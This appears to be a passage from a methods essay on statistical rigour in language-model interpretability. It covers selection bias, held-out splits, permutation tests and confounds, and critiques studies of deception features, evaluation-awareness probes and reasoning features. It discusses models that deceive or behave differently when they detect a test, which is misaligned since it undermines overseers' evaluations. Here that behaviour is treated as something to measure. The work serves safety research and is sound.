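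Treating 440 answers to 44 prompts as 440 independent observations is what biologists call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In the imaginary case above, this mistake would give a standard error of 1.9 points, while the actual uncertainty about new prompts is about 3.4 points. The usual fix is to average the answers to each prompt, then calculate the standard error across prompts.

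Selecting prompts can mislead in a similar way. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who group neurons by how active they were before a treatment. The quiet neurons will tend to look more active afterwards, because some were quiet only by chance. Suppose a model deceives on 20% of attempts at any prompt, and a researcher keeps only the prompts it first answered honestly. If she steers with a feature that has no effect on deception and samples again, about 20% of the new answers will be deceptive. To see that steering didn't cause this, she also has to resample the same prompts without steering.

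### Splitting the prompts three ways

The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets before looking at any activations:

1. Use the first set to rank the features and cut the list.
2. Use the second to choose the layer, the steering strength and the grading rules, and to settle on a final feature.
3. Use the third once, to measure the effect that goes in the paper.

If a researcher dislikes the final result and goes back to adjust the strength, the third set becomes part of the second, and she needs new prompts for the final test.

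In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers used a three-way split to test SAE features in two small Pythia models. They trained the SAEs on 60% of the data and used another 20% to label each feature with the next token it was most strongly associated with. On the last 20%, they ablated the features with the strongest associations and checked whether the model became worse at predicting the labelled token in particular. It did for 45% of the features, against 0.5% of control features that were about equally active. The labels therefore carried real information, but the ablations failed to support more than half of them. Some of those failures may be due to an insensitive test, but these were also fairly easy cases, because "comes before this token" is a far simpler label than "deception".

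The intervention has to be run on the final set of prompts, because measuring a feature's activation on new prompts does not measure its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, across four pairs of model and SAE. They used a linear probe to predict whether ablating a feature would make the model's answer more or less likely. Among ablations that had some effect, the probe's predictions were right in only 17 to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance. Predictions based on the model's gradients were right in 91 to 97% of cases.

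Splitting the prompts makes the test less precise. If someone selects with 22 of the 44 prompts and tests the winner on the other 22, the test has a standard error of about 9 points at a base rate of 20% and one answer per prompt. Its result is as likely to be too low as too high, whereas the best-of-1,000 result is too high by about 20 points on average. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest thinking of the selection data as what one gives up to have a specific hypothesis to test.

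### Splitting by family

Assigning prompts to the three sets one at a time does not fully separate the sets if some prompts are near copies of others. If 600 prompts are made from 30 scenarios in 20 wordings each, a random split will almost certainly put some wordings of every scenario in all three sets. A feature that responds to a few of the scenarios, such as those about selling used cars, could then do well in both selection and the test.

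The remedy is to keep each family of prompts, meaning all those from one scenario, template or source text, in a single set. Here that could mean 18 scenarios for selection, six for tuning and six for the test. Kriegeskorte's group similarly recommends that brain researchers keep whole scanning runs together, because noise in a scanner lasts longer than a single image. If odd-numbered images went in one set and even-numbered images in the other, both sets would contain much of the same noise.

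A test set of six scenarios with 20 wordings each is much closer to six observations than to 120. Writing many scenarios with a few wordings each is therefore better than writing a few scenarios with many wordings each.

### Nested cross-validation

When there are too few families for three separate sets, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher divides the families into, say, five groups. She sets one group aside, ranks the features and chooses the layer and strength on the other four, then tests her selection on the fifth. She does this five times, with a different test group each time, and averages the results. The procedure is called nested because she chooses the layer and strength through a smaller round of cross-validation within the four groups.

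Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the researcher must repeat every selection step from scratch in each round of cross-validation. If she ranks the features once on all the prompts and cross-validates only the last step, she makes the same error that produced an apparent signal in random numbers.

If the selected feature differs between rounds, the average shows how well the selection procedure works but does not support a claim about any particular feature. If the same feature is selected in all five rounds, the average is better evidence about that feature, though a fresh test set would still be better for the final claim.

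### Comparing the winner with other winners

A permutation test shows how good the best feature would look if the labels meant nothing. It needs no separate test set:

1. Calculate d for every feature and record the highest value.
2. Shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the prompts, keeping families together.
3. Calculate d for every feature again and record the new highest value.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 999.

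The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number in which the highest value was at least as high as the original one. Méloux and colleagues use the same formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The two versions answer different questions. Shuffled labels show whether a feature is associated with the label at all, and random networks show whether the association depends on what the model learned.

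The original feature should be compared with the highest-scoring feature from each shuffle because it was also chosen for having the highest score. With 16,384 independent features and 50 prompts per side, the highest d exceeds about 0.9 in only 5% of shuffles, so a feature with a d of 0.8 would not pass at the 5% level. Without allowing for the search, the same feature would have a p-value of around 0.0001. Shuffling also accounts for correlated and rarely active features, because every round uses the same features with the same activations.

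Steering experiments may have no labels to shuffle. One can instead steer with 1,000 random directions of the same size as the features, on the same prompts, and record the strongest effect. This takes a lot of compute, and random directions may differ from features in other ways, but comparing the best feature with the best random direction is much fairer than comparing it with the average random direction.

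Researchers who want a whole list of features can instead control the expected share of false ones. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for 512 features of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He made an artificial copy of each feature that resembled it statistically but had no link of its own to the sentiment labels. He then kept the features that predicted sentiment sufficiently better than their copies. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 features passed.

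Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no signal, but failing such a test does not show that. The guarantee also depends on treating the activations as normally distributed, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero. He supports the selection with a classifier that was 77.4% accurate, but that accuracy was measured on the classifier's training data, so this evidence is also circular.

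Selective inference methods instead work out every dataset that would have led to the same choice and judge the result only against those. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) automates this for a broad class of selection procedures. For interpretability, though, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple testing across thousands of neurons as something statisticians could still develop. Until they do, separate prompts are the safer choice for a procedure with as many steps as the one in Wang and colleagues' study.

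### Fixing the prediction in advance

A researcher with a held-out set can still choose the grading rule, the number of prompts or the comparison after seeing the results. To prevent this, she can write down the prediction before the test data exist. She might write, "Adding this feature at layer 20 and strength 0.4 will raise the share of deceptive answers by at least 10 points on 200 new prompts from 40 new scenarios." She should also record the grader, the comparison and what result would count as a failure.

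Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, makes this the first stage of a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers register a prediction and test it blind, then intervene with controls and a range of strengths, and finally test the claim under new conditions without readjusting anything. When Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet the thresholds set in advance, so it can reject ideas that looked promising. The blind test used 300 newly trained networks. Training that many copies of a frontier model is impractical, so most work on language models has to use new prompts as the new data.

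Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, applied the idea to larger models. They studied cases in which a model writes the wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the criteria for success, froze these choices in version control, and then scored 2,253 new cases. Of 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and the paper reports the six that failed.

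In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 new errors in one type of calculus problem. No one had chosen these errors for their response to steering, but with only 14 cases, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly 100%. The same method corrected almost no errors in Phi-4, although it had located the sign decision in that model just as clearly.

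Checking results as they come in and stopping when they look good is another form of selection. Either the number of prompts should be fixed from the start, or the test should remain valid under repeated checking. Asiaee (2026) proposes a test designed to do so in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. For the rest of the record, *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) points to a short template by Hofman and colleagues, which covers the research question, variables, data, metrics and baselines.

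### What a random split cannot do

None of these remedies removes a confound. If role-play separates the deceptive prompts from the honest ones, it does so in all three sets, and a feature that tracks role-play will do as well on the third set as on the first. Splitting the prompts by family does not help, because every deceptive family has the same confound. The feature will also meet a prediction written down in advance, and it will pass the permutation test, since shuffling the labels breaks their link with role-play as well as with deception.

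The same applies to effects that occur only on some kinds of prompt. Agarwal and colleagues generated their new determinant problems to the same specification as the old ones, with whole numbers from −5 to 5, so their test cannot show whether the direction works on other kinds of determinant. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), researchers preregistered a set of interventions on the language model Mamba-2. They repeated 102 of the experiments on a second collection of text and found that one of their findings, about how the model handles line breaks, held only for the first.

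The same problem occurs in neuroscience. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that over 3,000 studies in the field may have presented existing knowledge as a new discovery because they did not test their hypotheses against what was already known. He recommends building the known facts into a comparison model and testing whether the new claim explains anything more. For a deception feature, the known facts include each prompt's topic, length and format. If these predict the labels as well as the feature does, the researcher needs a better contrast set or different kinds of prompts.

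## Writing prompts in which topic and format do not reveal the label

If most of the deceptive texts in a contrast set are about finance and most of the honest ones are about cooking, the difference between their average activations is partly a direction for finance. Contrastive selection will then favour finance features, and steering with that difference will make the model talk about money.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately confounded a dataset to measure how much this harms steering. For each of ten concepts, they computed one steering direction from examples with a natural mix of topics and another from the same number of examples, about 90% of them from a single cluster of topics. The directions from the skewed examples had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction for the topic. The steering score, which runs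 from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed examples. Subtracting the topic's direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic explains the loss.

They could subtract it only because they knew which topic they had planted. They also propose a method that needs no topic labels. It filters out directions along which texts for other concepts vary a lot, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed examples. But it can keep a confound that appears only in the target's texts, so the prompts still need to be written carefully.

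### Confounds to look for

| Confound | How it gets in | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Lies about fraud, honest answers about geography | Write both sides about the same facts |
| Format | Tests are multiple-choice, user messages are free text | Use both formats on both sides |
| Length | Benchmark questions are longer than chat messages | Match the lengths |
| Register | Tests are formal, users are casual | Rewrite some of each in the other's tone |
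| Source corpus | Each side comes from a different collection | Take both labels from every source |
| Instruction | Only the deceptive prompts ask for deception | Compare different answers to one prompt |
| Answer wording | The behaviour always ends in the same word | Balance the answers on each side |

The source corpus is the hardest confound to remove because it introduces others. Two corpora can differ in topic, spelling and punctuation, and different language models may have written them.

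It is easy to miss that the wording of an answer can reveal the label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which models label pairs of statements as "contradiction" or "entailment". When the right label was "contradiction", correct answers almost always used that word and incorrect answers used "entailment". Subtracting the average activations for incorrect answers from those for correct answers therefore gives a direction for preferring the word "contradiction". Steering with it could raise the score on contradictions without improving the model's reasoning.

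The system prompt can also reveal the label. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character such as a flat-earther, so every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the standard prompt. They scored existing lie detectors on these answers, then again with both answers placed after the character prompt, using AUROC, the chance of ranking a true answer above a false one. Two detectors trained on data in which an instruction revealed the label fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and from 0.862 to 0.438. A detector trained on true and false answers to the same prompts barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. But it did worst of the detectors when false answers followed a formatting instruction and true ones broke it, so removing one confound had left another.

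### Benchmark format and evaluation context

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. A model that behaves better when tested would make safety evaluations misleading, so researchers have looked in models' activations for a difference between testing and use. They often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, and chat messages rarely do.

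In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from context with a 2×2 design that crossed context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) with format (benchmark or conversational). The benchmark-format evaluation prompts were questions from the standard tests MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The conversational deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. For benchmark-format deployment prompts, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The conversational evaluation prompts were the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

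The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew as many messages as questions from each band, for 1,076 of each. This matching covered only the two cells used to train the standard probe. The rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

DeepSeek-V3 had also filled in answers in some of its rewrites, and Devbunova removed them. The share of multiple-choice rewrites that the standard probe classified as evaluations then rose from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the filled-in answers had made the format effect look smaller than it was.

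The probes used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages, while the paired probe learned from all four cells. This table gives the share of prompts that each classified as evaluations at layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
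| Evaluation, conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded almost entirely to format. It gave similar results at the other layers Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31. Rewriting the user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout made little difference, and the probe still classified about 0% of them as evaluations.

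### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying context, but it may instead have learned where each prompt came from. All of the deployment prompts, and none of the evaluation prompts, began as ShareGPT messages. A probe could get the scores in the table by recognising MuTual dialogue and by distinguishing original benchmark questions from DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. The paired probe was tested on 20% of the same pool of prompts, so its test results cannot rule this out.

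The conversational evaluations make this explanation more likely. In MuTual's full task, a model reads a dialogue and reasons about what comes next. The first line alone is something a person might say, and Devbunova describes the cell as an approximation. A model seems unlikely to recognise all of these opening lines as tests, but a probe could easily recognise their style.

The paired probe also classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations. This is consistent with the probe having learned to identify particular prompt sources, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because most of these prompts are plain harmful requests, which the model may not represent as tests.

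Adding a cell of conversational evaluation prompts made from ShareGPT messages would provide strong evidence about whether the paired probe has learned context or sources. DeepSeek-V3 could rewrite one batch of new ShareGPT messages to include a remark making clear that the sender is checking the assistant before release, and a second batch to include an equally long remark about something else. Both batches would then have the same source, format and rewriter. The probe should classify only the first batch as evaluations if it has learned context, and both batches as deployment if it has learned sources.

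### Keeping the task the same and changing the frame

Another method is to put the same task into both contexts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Pairing each of the first six with each of the second gave 36 directions per model, all built from identical task text.

This removed topic and source but left the wording of the frame. Two directions built with the same pair of frames and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for different pairs of frames. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the deployment frame moved the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82, so the choice of frame decided whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Four models are few, but the trend for a given pair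 of frames was much the same on separate halves of the test prompts, so it was not just noise. Someone using this design needs many frames and should report the result for each. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine frames, even on generous assumptions.

The prompts used to score a direction can be confounded too. Noël scored the directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which several evaluation-awareness studies use. Its "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also took an earlier study's prompt pairs and randomly swapped the sides of some pairs, so the resulting directions should carry no information about evaluation. These directions reached 70–116% of that study's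 published scores.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) have the same problem at the scoring stage. They built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model is told it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested it by comparing WildChat user messages with prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models. They checked this against a random direction, but a direction that responds to the style of MASK prompts would also pass that check.

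### Several measures of evaluation awareness

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and used Devbunova's 2×2 prompts in one experiment. They asked models directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation. On ordinary transcripts, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the 2×2 prompts, the best model's AUROC was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B Instruct's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Gemma gave high scores to benchmark-format prompts whether or not they were evaluations.

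This supports Devbunova's finding about format, though the drop partly reflects the MuTual cell. There, a model is marked wrong if it takes a single line of dialogue for ordinary conversation, though a person might well do the same.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal signal is more robust than the models' answers. They trained a probe on the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on altered versions of other prompts from the set. The alterations cut Gemma 2 9B Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. However, the alterations used to test the probe added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a set format. The original difference between multiple-choice questions and user requests remained, so a probe that relied on it would also have scored well.

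Their exploratory look at SAE features in Gemma 3 1B Instruct shows how to use a 2×2 design on a single feature. Call the feature's average activation a on benchmark-format evaluations, b on benchmark-format deployment prompts, c on conversational evaluations and d on conversational deployment prompts. Then:

context effect = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

format effect = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)]

The usual contrast between benchmark questions and chat messages is a − d, which is the sum of the two effects. It cannot show how much is due to each. These are the averages for two features that were more active on evaluation prompts overall:

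| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| a: evaluation, benchmark format | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| b: deployment, benchmark format | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| c: evaluation, conversational | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| d: deployment, conversational | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Feature 547 has a context effect of about 15 and a format effect of about −27. The usual contrast gives −12, which would have made 547 look like a deployment feature. The context effect comes entirely from the MuTual lines, and user messages rewritten in an academic tone activated the feature just as strongly (46.6). Feature 15800 is active on original benchmark questions but not on the rewrites or MuTual. An evaluation feature should have both a − b and c − d clearly above zero, and neither 547 nor 15800 does.

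The title's claim that evaluation awareness is "not one capability" is based on correlations among six measures. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at spotting evaluations changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (−0.79). Their ability to spot evaluations in transcripts did not correlate significantly with their results on the 2×2 prompts (−0.18) or with the best probe score (−0.11).

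Poor measurement could also produce such low correlations. A measure's reliability, R, is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models. On average, the measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed √R. For probe scores based on one pair of frames, Noël found reliabilities between 0.012 and 0.263 in three families of models, which gives ceilings of about 0.11 to 0.51. A weak correlation with a probe score is therefore poor evidence that the measures capture different abilities, though they may well do so.

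### Instructed and unprompted deception

Models rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often get deceptive texts by telling a model to deceive, but the instruction then reveals the label. In Luikham's instructed dataset, the system prompt tells the model to answer either honestly or deceptively, and the label comes from that instruction rather than from what the model wrote. Probes trained and tested on this dataset were 100% accurate, but they could have achieved this by detecting the instruction.

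At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction but has not begun to answer. The instructed and spontaneous directions at that token were almost unrelated, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. The instructed direction there may mostly represent having been told to lie.

Even so, the direction affected prompts that contained no instruction to fabricate. Adding it raised their average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, compared with 45.9 for the spontaneous direction. Adding the direction may work much like adding the instruction to the prompt. Subtracting it is a better test, because these prompts had no instruction to cancel. Subtraction turned 97% of fabricated answers into honest ones, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The number of cases was small, but the direction seems to capture something that also matters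 for unprompted fabrication.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested lie detectors on deceptive answers that two Llama models had written with and without an instruction to deceive. The detectors ranked the deceptive answer above the truthful answer in the same scenario 90–100% of the time when the deception was instructed, but 53–72% of the time when it was unprompted. At the threshold in use, they flagged only 9% of unprompted lies from the 8B model and 2% from the 70B model. The overall AUROCs were still 0.94 and 0.98 because unprompted lies made up less than a tenth of the deceptive answers.

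Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the unprompted lies are subtle. Some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. A model told to deceive may also deceive more blatantly, which would be a further confound. One could separate the effect of the instruction from that of blatantness by having people rate how misleading each answer is, then comparing instructed and unprompted lies with similar ratings.

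A good way to remove the instruction to lie or be honest is to sample many answers to each prompt without it, and keep the prompts to which the model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. This works only for activations during the answer, because the lies and the truthful answers follow the same prompt, so the activations at its last token are identical.

### A procedure for a new dataset

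1. **List the confounds.** Give someone a mixed sample of prompts without labels, ask them to sort it into two piles, and have them write down what they went by. Add anything from the table of confounds that applies.
2. **Cross the worst one or two with the label.** These are usually format, source corpus or the presence of an instruction. Crossing one confound takes four cells and crossing two takes eight, so it is rarely practical to cross more. Every source should supply prompts with both labels.
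3. **Match the rest.** Match length, topic and register across all the cells, including those used only for testing. Do not match on something that is part of the behaviour. If deceptive answers leave out a key fact, for example, forcing them to include it makes them honest.
4. **Try to predict the label from surface properties.** Train a simple classifier that sees the text but not the model's activations, and test it on families of prompts it has not seen.

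For the last step, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has a useful starting list: the number of characters, words, capitalised words, digits and commas, whether the question mentions a year, and whether it ends in a question mark. Line breaks and lettered options are worth adding. A second classifier should use the words in the prompt. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595 while the words gave 0.993, so checking only length would have wrongly suggested that the prompts barely revealed the label.

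Properties unrelated to the behaviour should predict the label no better than they predict shuffled labels. Words are harder to judge, because some behaviours have their own vocabulary. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.904 for toxicity, as expected, since toxic texts contain toxic words. For sentiment, it reached 0.83, while a method using activations, which can handle phrases such as "not bad", reached 0.97.

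The margin between a probe and a word classifier can be much smaller. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word classifier scored within 0.01–0.03 of the probes for flattering or overly agreeable answers from Gemma 3 12B, and within 0.03–0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B. With this dataset, we cannot rule out that the Gemma probes rely on wording, though the small margin does not prove that they do. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) has stronger evidence against reliance on wording. Its word classifier, trained on synthetic conversations, did significantly worse than the probe on separate evaluation datasets, where the quirks of the synthetic text were less likely to help.

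If the surface classifier still does well after crossing and matching, the prompts it gets wrong can help show whether a feature tracks evaluation or the surface. They might include real user messages that look like benchmark questions, or tests that look like chat. A feature that tracks evaluation should classify these prompts correctly, while one that tracks the surface should make the same mistakes as the classifier. Writing more prompts of both kinds also weakens the confound.

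## Trying to break the feature's label

Even a carefully written contrast set may contain a confound nobody thought of, so a researcher who has named a feature should try to prove the name wrong (falsification). A feature that stands for reasoning, for example, should be active on reasoning in unfamiliar words and inactive on text that only sounds like reasoning. The researcher can look for texts that contradict either prediction.

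Several groups have reported features for reasoning. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) selected features using vocabulary typical of reasoning. Amplifying these features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the model's written reasoning 20.5% longer. Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to disprove the label "reasoning" for features selected by contrast.

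### The candidates

Ma and colleagues took their reasoning texts from either worked solutions to maths problems or step-by-step answers to general questions, and their ordinary texts from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English writing. They cut 1,000 texts from each corpus to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in each text, and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. They did this for 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning corpus.

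The average d of 0.675 to 1.043 is too large to be due to chance, but the separation is modest. If activations are roughly normal, a d of 0.8 means that a reasoning text activates the feature more than an ordinary one does about 71% of the time. In one set-up, the researchers ranked features directly by this percentage, and even the top 100 averaged only 66.7%, which makes them poor detectors of reasoning text.

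The candidates also depended heavily on the corpus. In the six Gemma 3 set-ups, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features selected with maths solutions were also selected with general questions. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens may have increased this dependence, because a written solution often begins with a plan, and a short extract leaves out most of the working.

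### Why sparsity favours "wait"

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features for cue words. They model the activations on a reasoning text as a cue plus varied content:

h = av₁ + bg

The cue, such as the word "wait", has strength a and always points in the same direction, v₁. The content has strength b and points in a random direction g, spread evenly over k − 1 other dimensions. The dictionary has one feature for the cue and one for each dimension of the content, so it could represent both in full.

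However, an SAE has to rebuild the model's activations using few features. In one common design, it minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the feature activations. The best solution reduces every feature activation by λ/2 and sets any that were smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is a single feature activation, so it loses λ/2 only once, while the content is spread across many small ones, most of which are set to zero.

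The theorem puts an upper limit on how much of the content survives:

E[‖z₂:ₖ‖²] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · (1/u) · exp(−u²/2), where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The left side is the average sum of the squared activations of the content features, which would be b² without the penalty. As the content spreads over more dimensions, u grows and the limit falls exponentially. k does not affect the cue.

Suppose the cue and the content are equally strong (a = b = 1) and λ is 0.5. The exact expression in the proof then gives these shares:

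| Dimensions of content | Content retained | Cue retained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 56% |
| 16 | 15% | 56% |
| 64 | 1.2% | 56% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K most active features. Such SAEs retain at most on the order of K log k / k of the content, which is a small share when K is much smaller than k.

The theorem assumes that the content shares no direction across texts. If all cases of backtracking (abandoning one approach for another) shared a direction regardless of wording, an SAE could represent it as easily as "wait". The theorem therefore explains why contrastive selection might find cue words, but only experiments can show whether reasoning has a direction of its own.

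### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Token injection tests whether a few words are enough to activate a feature. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning corpus. They inserted these into ordinary texts, usually three tokens in a text of 64, and compared activations on 500 texts with the insertion and 500 without. They tried eight methods, including putting the words at the start, scattering them and replacing other words. The method with the largest d decided the feature's class:

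| Class | d | p | How often a text with the insertion scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | 64–71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | 56–64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | | |

The last column again assumes normal activations, and guessing would give 50%.

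In the 14 main set-ups, 45–90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. That range includes weak responses, which barely separate the two groups of texts. The share with a large effect was 23–66%, but only 1–8% in two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so the finding does not hold equally for all models and SAEs.

Taking the strongest of eight results lets chance inflate the effect, but only slightly. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so if none of the eight methods had any effect, the largest d would average about 0.09 and rarely reach 0.2. The selection matters more for interpreting the percentages, which include any feature that responded to at least one kind of insertion, even if the other seven methods did nothing.

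A bigger problem is that the paper describes no comparison with random words. In one set-up, putting the three cue words at the start of the text had the largest effect for 69.7% of features, but any three words there might change the activations in the rest of the text. A feature is token-driven in the intended sense only if its own cue words have a clearly larger effect than other words in the same position.

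It also matters how much of the original difference the inserted words reproduce. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the candidate features' median activation was 26.2 without the words, 68.5 with them and 144.2 on maths solutions, which suggests that the words account for about a third of the difference for a typical feature. The corresponding averages were 416.5, 549.8 and 558.3. By that measure the words reproduce nearly all of the difference, but a few features with very large activations dominate the averages.

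Even a large response to "wait" does not prove that a feature detects only the word. People and models often write "wait" when they are about to reconsider something, and Ma and colleagues accept that such words can be a real part of expressing reasoning. A feature could respond to both the word and the reconsidering. Testing this requires texts in which someone reconsiders without using the word.

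### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues looked for counterexamples to the reasoning label for up to 20 context-dependent features in each set-up. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top words, some reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and its activation at each token. Gemini proposed what the feature might be detecting, then wrote five non-reasoning texts that fitted this proposal and five reasoning texts that avoided it.

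A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning corpus. A text with reasoning counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended when it had found three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

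Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on "First, I need to" at the start of a maths solution, and just as active on the phrase in a text about wiping a table. It was barely active when Gemini solved a sum about marbles without using the phrase. "First, I need to" is clearly a better label for the feature than "reasoning".

Other counterexamples are doubtful. In one of the texts supposedly without reasoning, someone hiding from guards works out how to reach a ventilation shaft. The study's own definition of reasoning includes deliberate planning, so a reasoning feature ought to be active there. In another case, the original passage plans an answer about AI ethics, but its supposed paraphrase drops the deliberation and just states where the ethical risks are greatest. Ma and colleagues reviewed the counterexamples by hand, but Gemini both wrote them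 and made the final classification.

### Could any feature have passed?

The search used no feature with a well-established label as a control, so it is unclear whether a good feature could have passed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give some idea of how good features perform in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model short passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer.

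They also checked that the new passages were similar to the feature's usual examples. Human raters judged passages without knowing whether each was a real example, an example written for another feature, or a new passage that had failed to activate the feature. The raters found 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated all the passages written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related, so they were not approving everything. Ma and colleagues describe no blind check of this kind.

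A feature can fail the search even if it misses very few texts. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of reasoning texts, whatever their wording. Gemini can write 50 reasoning texts in ten rounds, and the feature will miss about five of them. If the texts are independent, the chance that it misses at least three is 89%. A search designed to find weaknesses would find even more misses, and it could find false positives in the same way.

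The speed of the search is more informative than the fact that nothing passed. Ma and colleagues give figures for 153 features, and the search finished within two rounds for 75% of them. By then Gemini had written at most ten reasoning texts, and our 90% feature would have missed at least three of ten only 7% of the time. Most of the candidates were therefore probably much worse, although Gemini was writing texts to defeat them. Three features lasted all ten rounds and would have been worth a closer look.

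The simplest check on the search would have been to run it on a feature with an undisputed label, such as one for French text. If Gemini had found three counterexamples of each kind for that feature too, the pass mark would have been too strict. The share of texts classified correctly would also have been more useful than a count of failures, because a longer search finds more failures.

### The small steering test

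Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three features at layer 22, adding each direction at twice the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning corpus. They measured accuracy on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Feature | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
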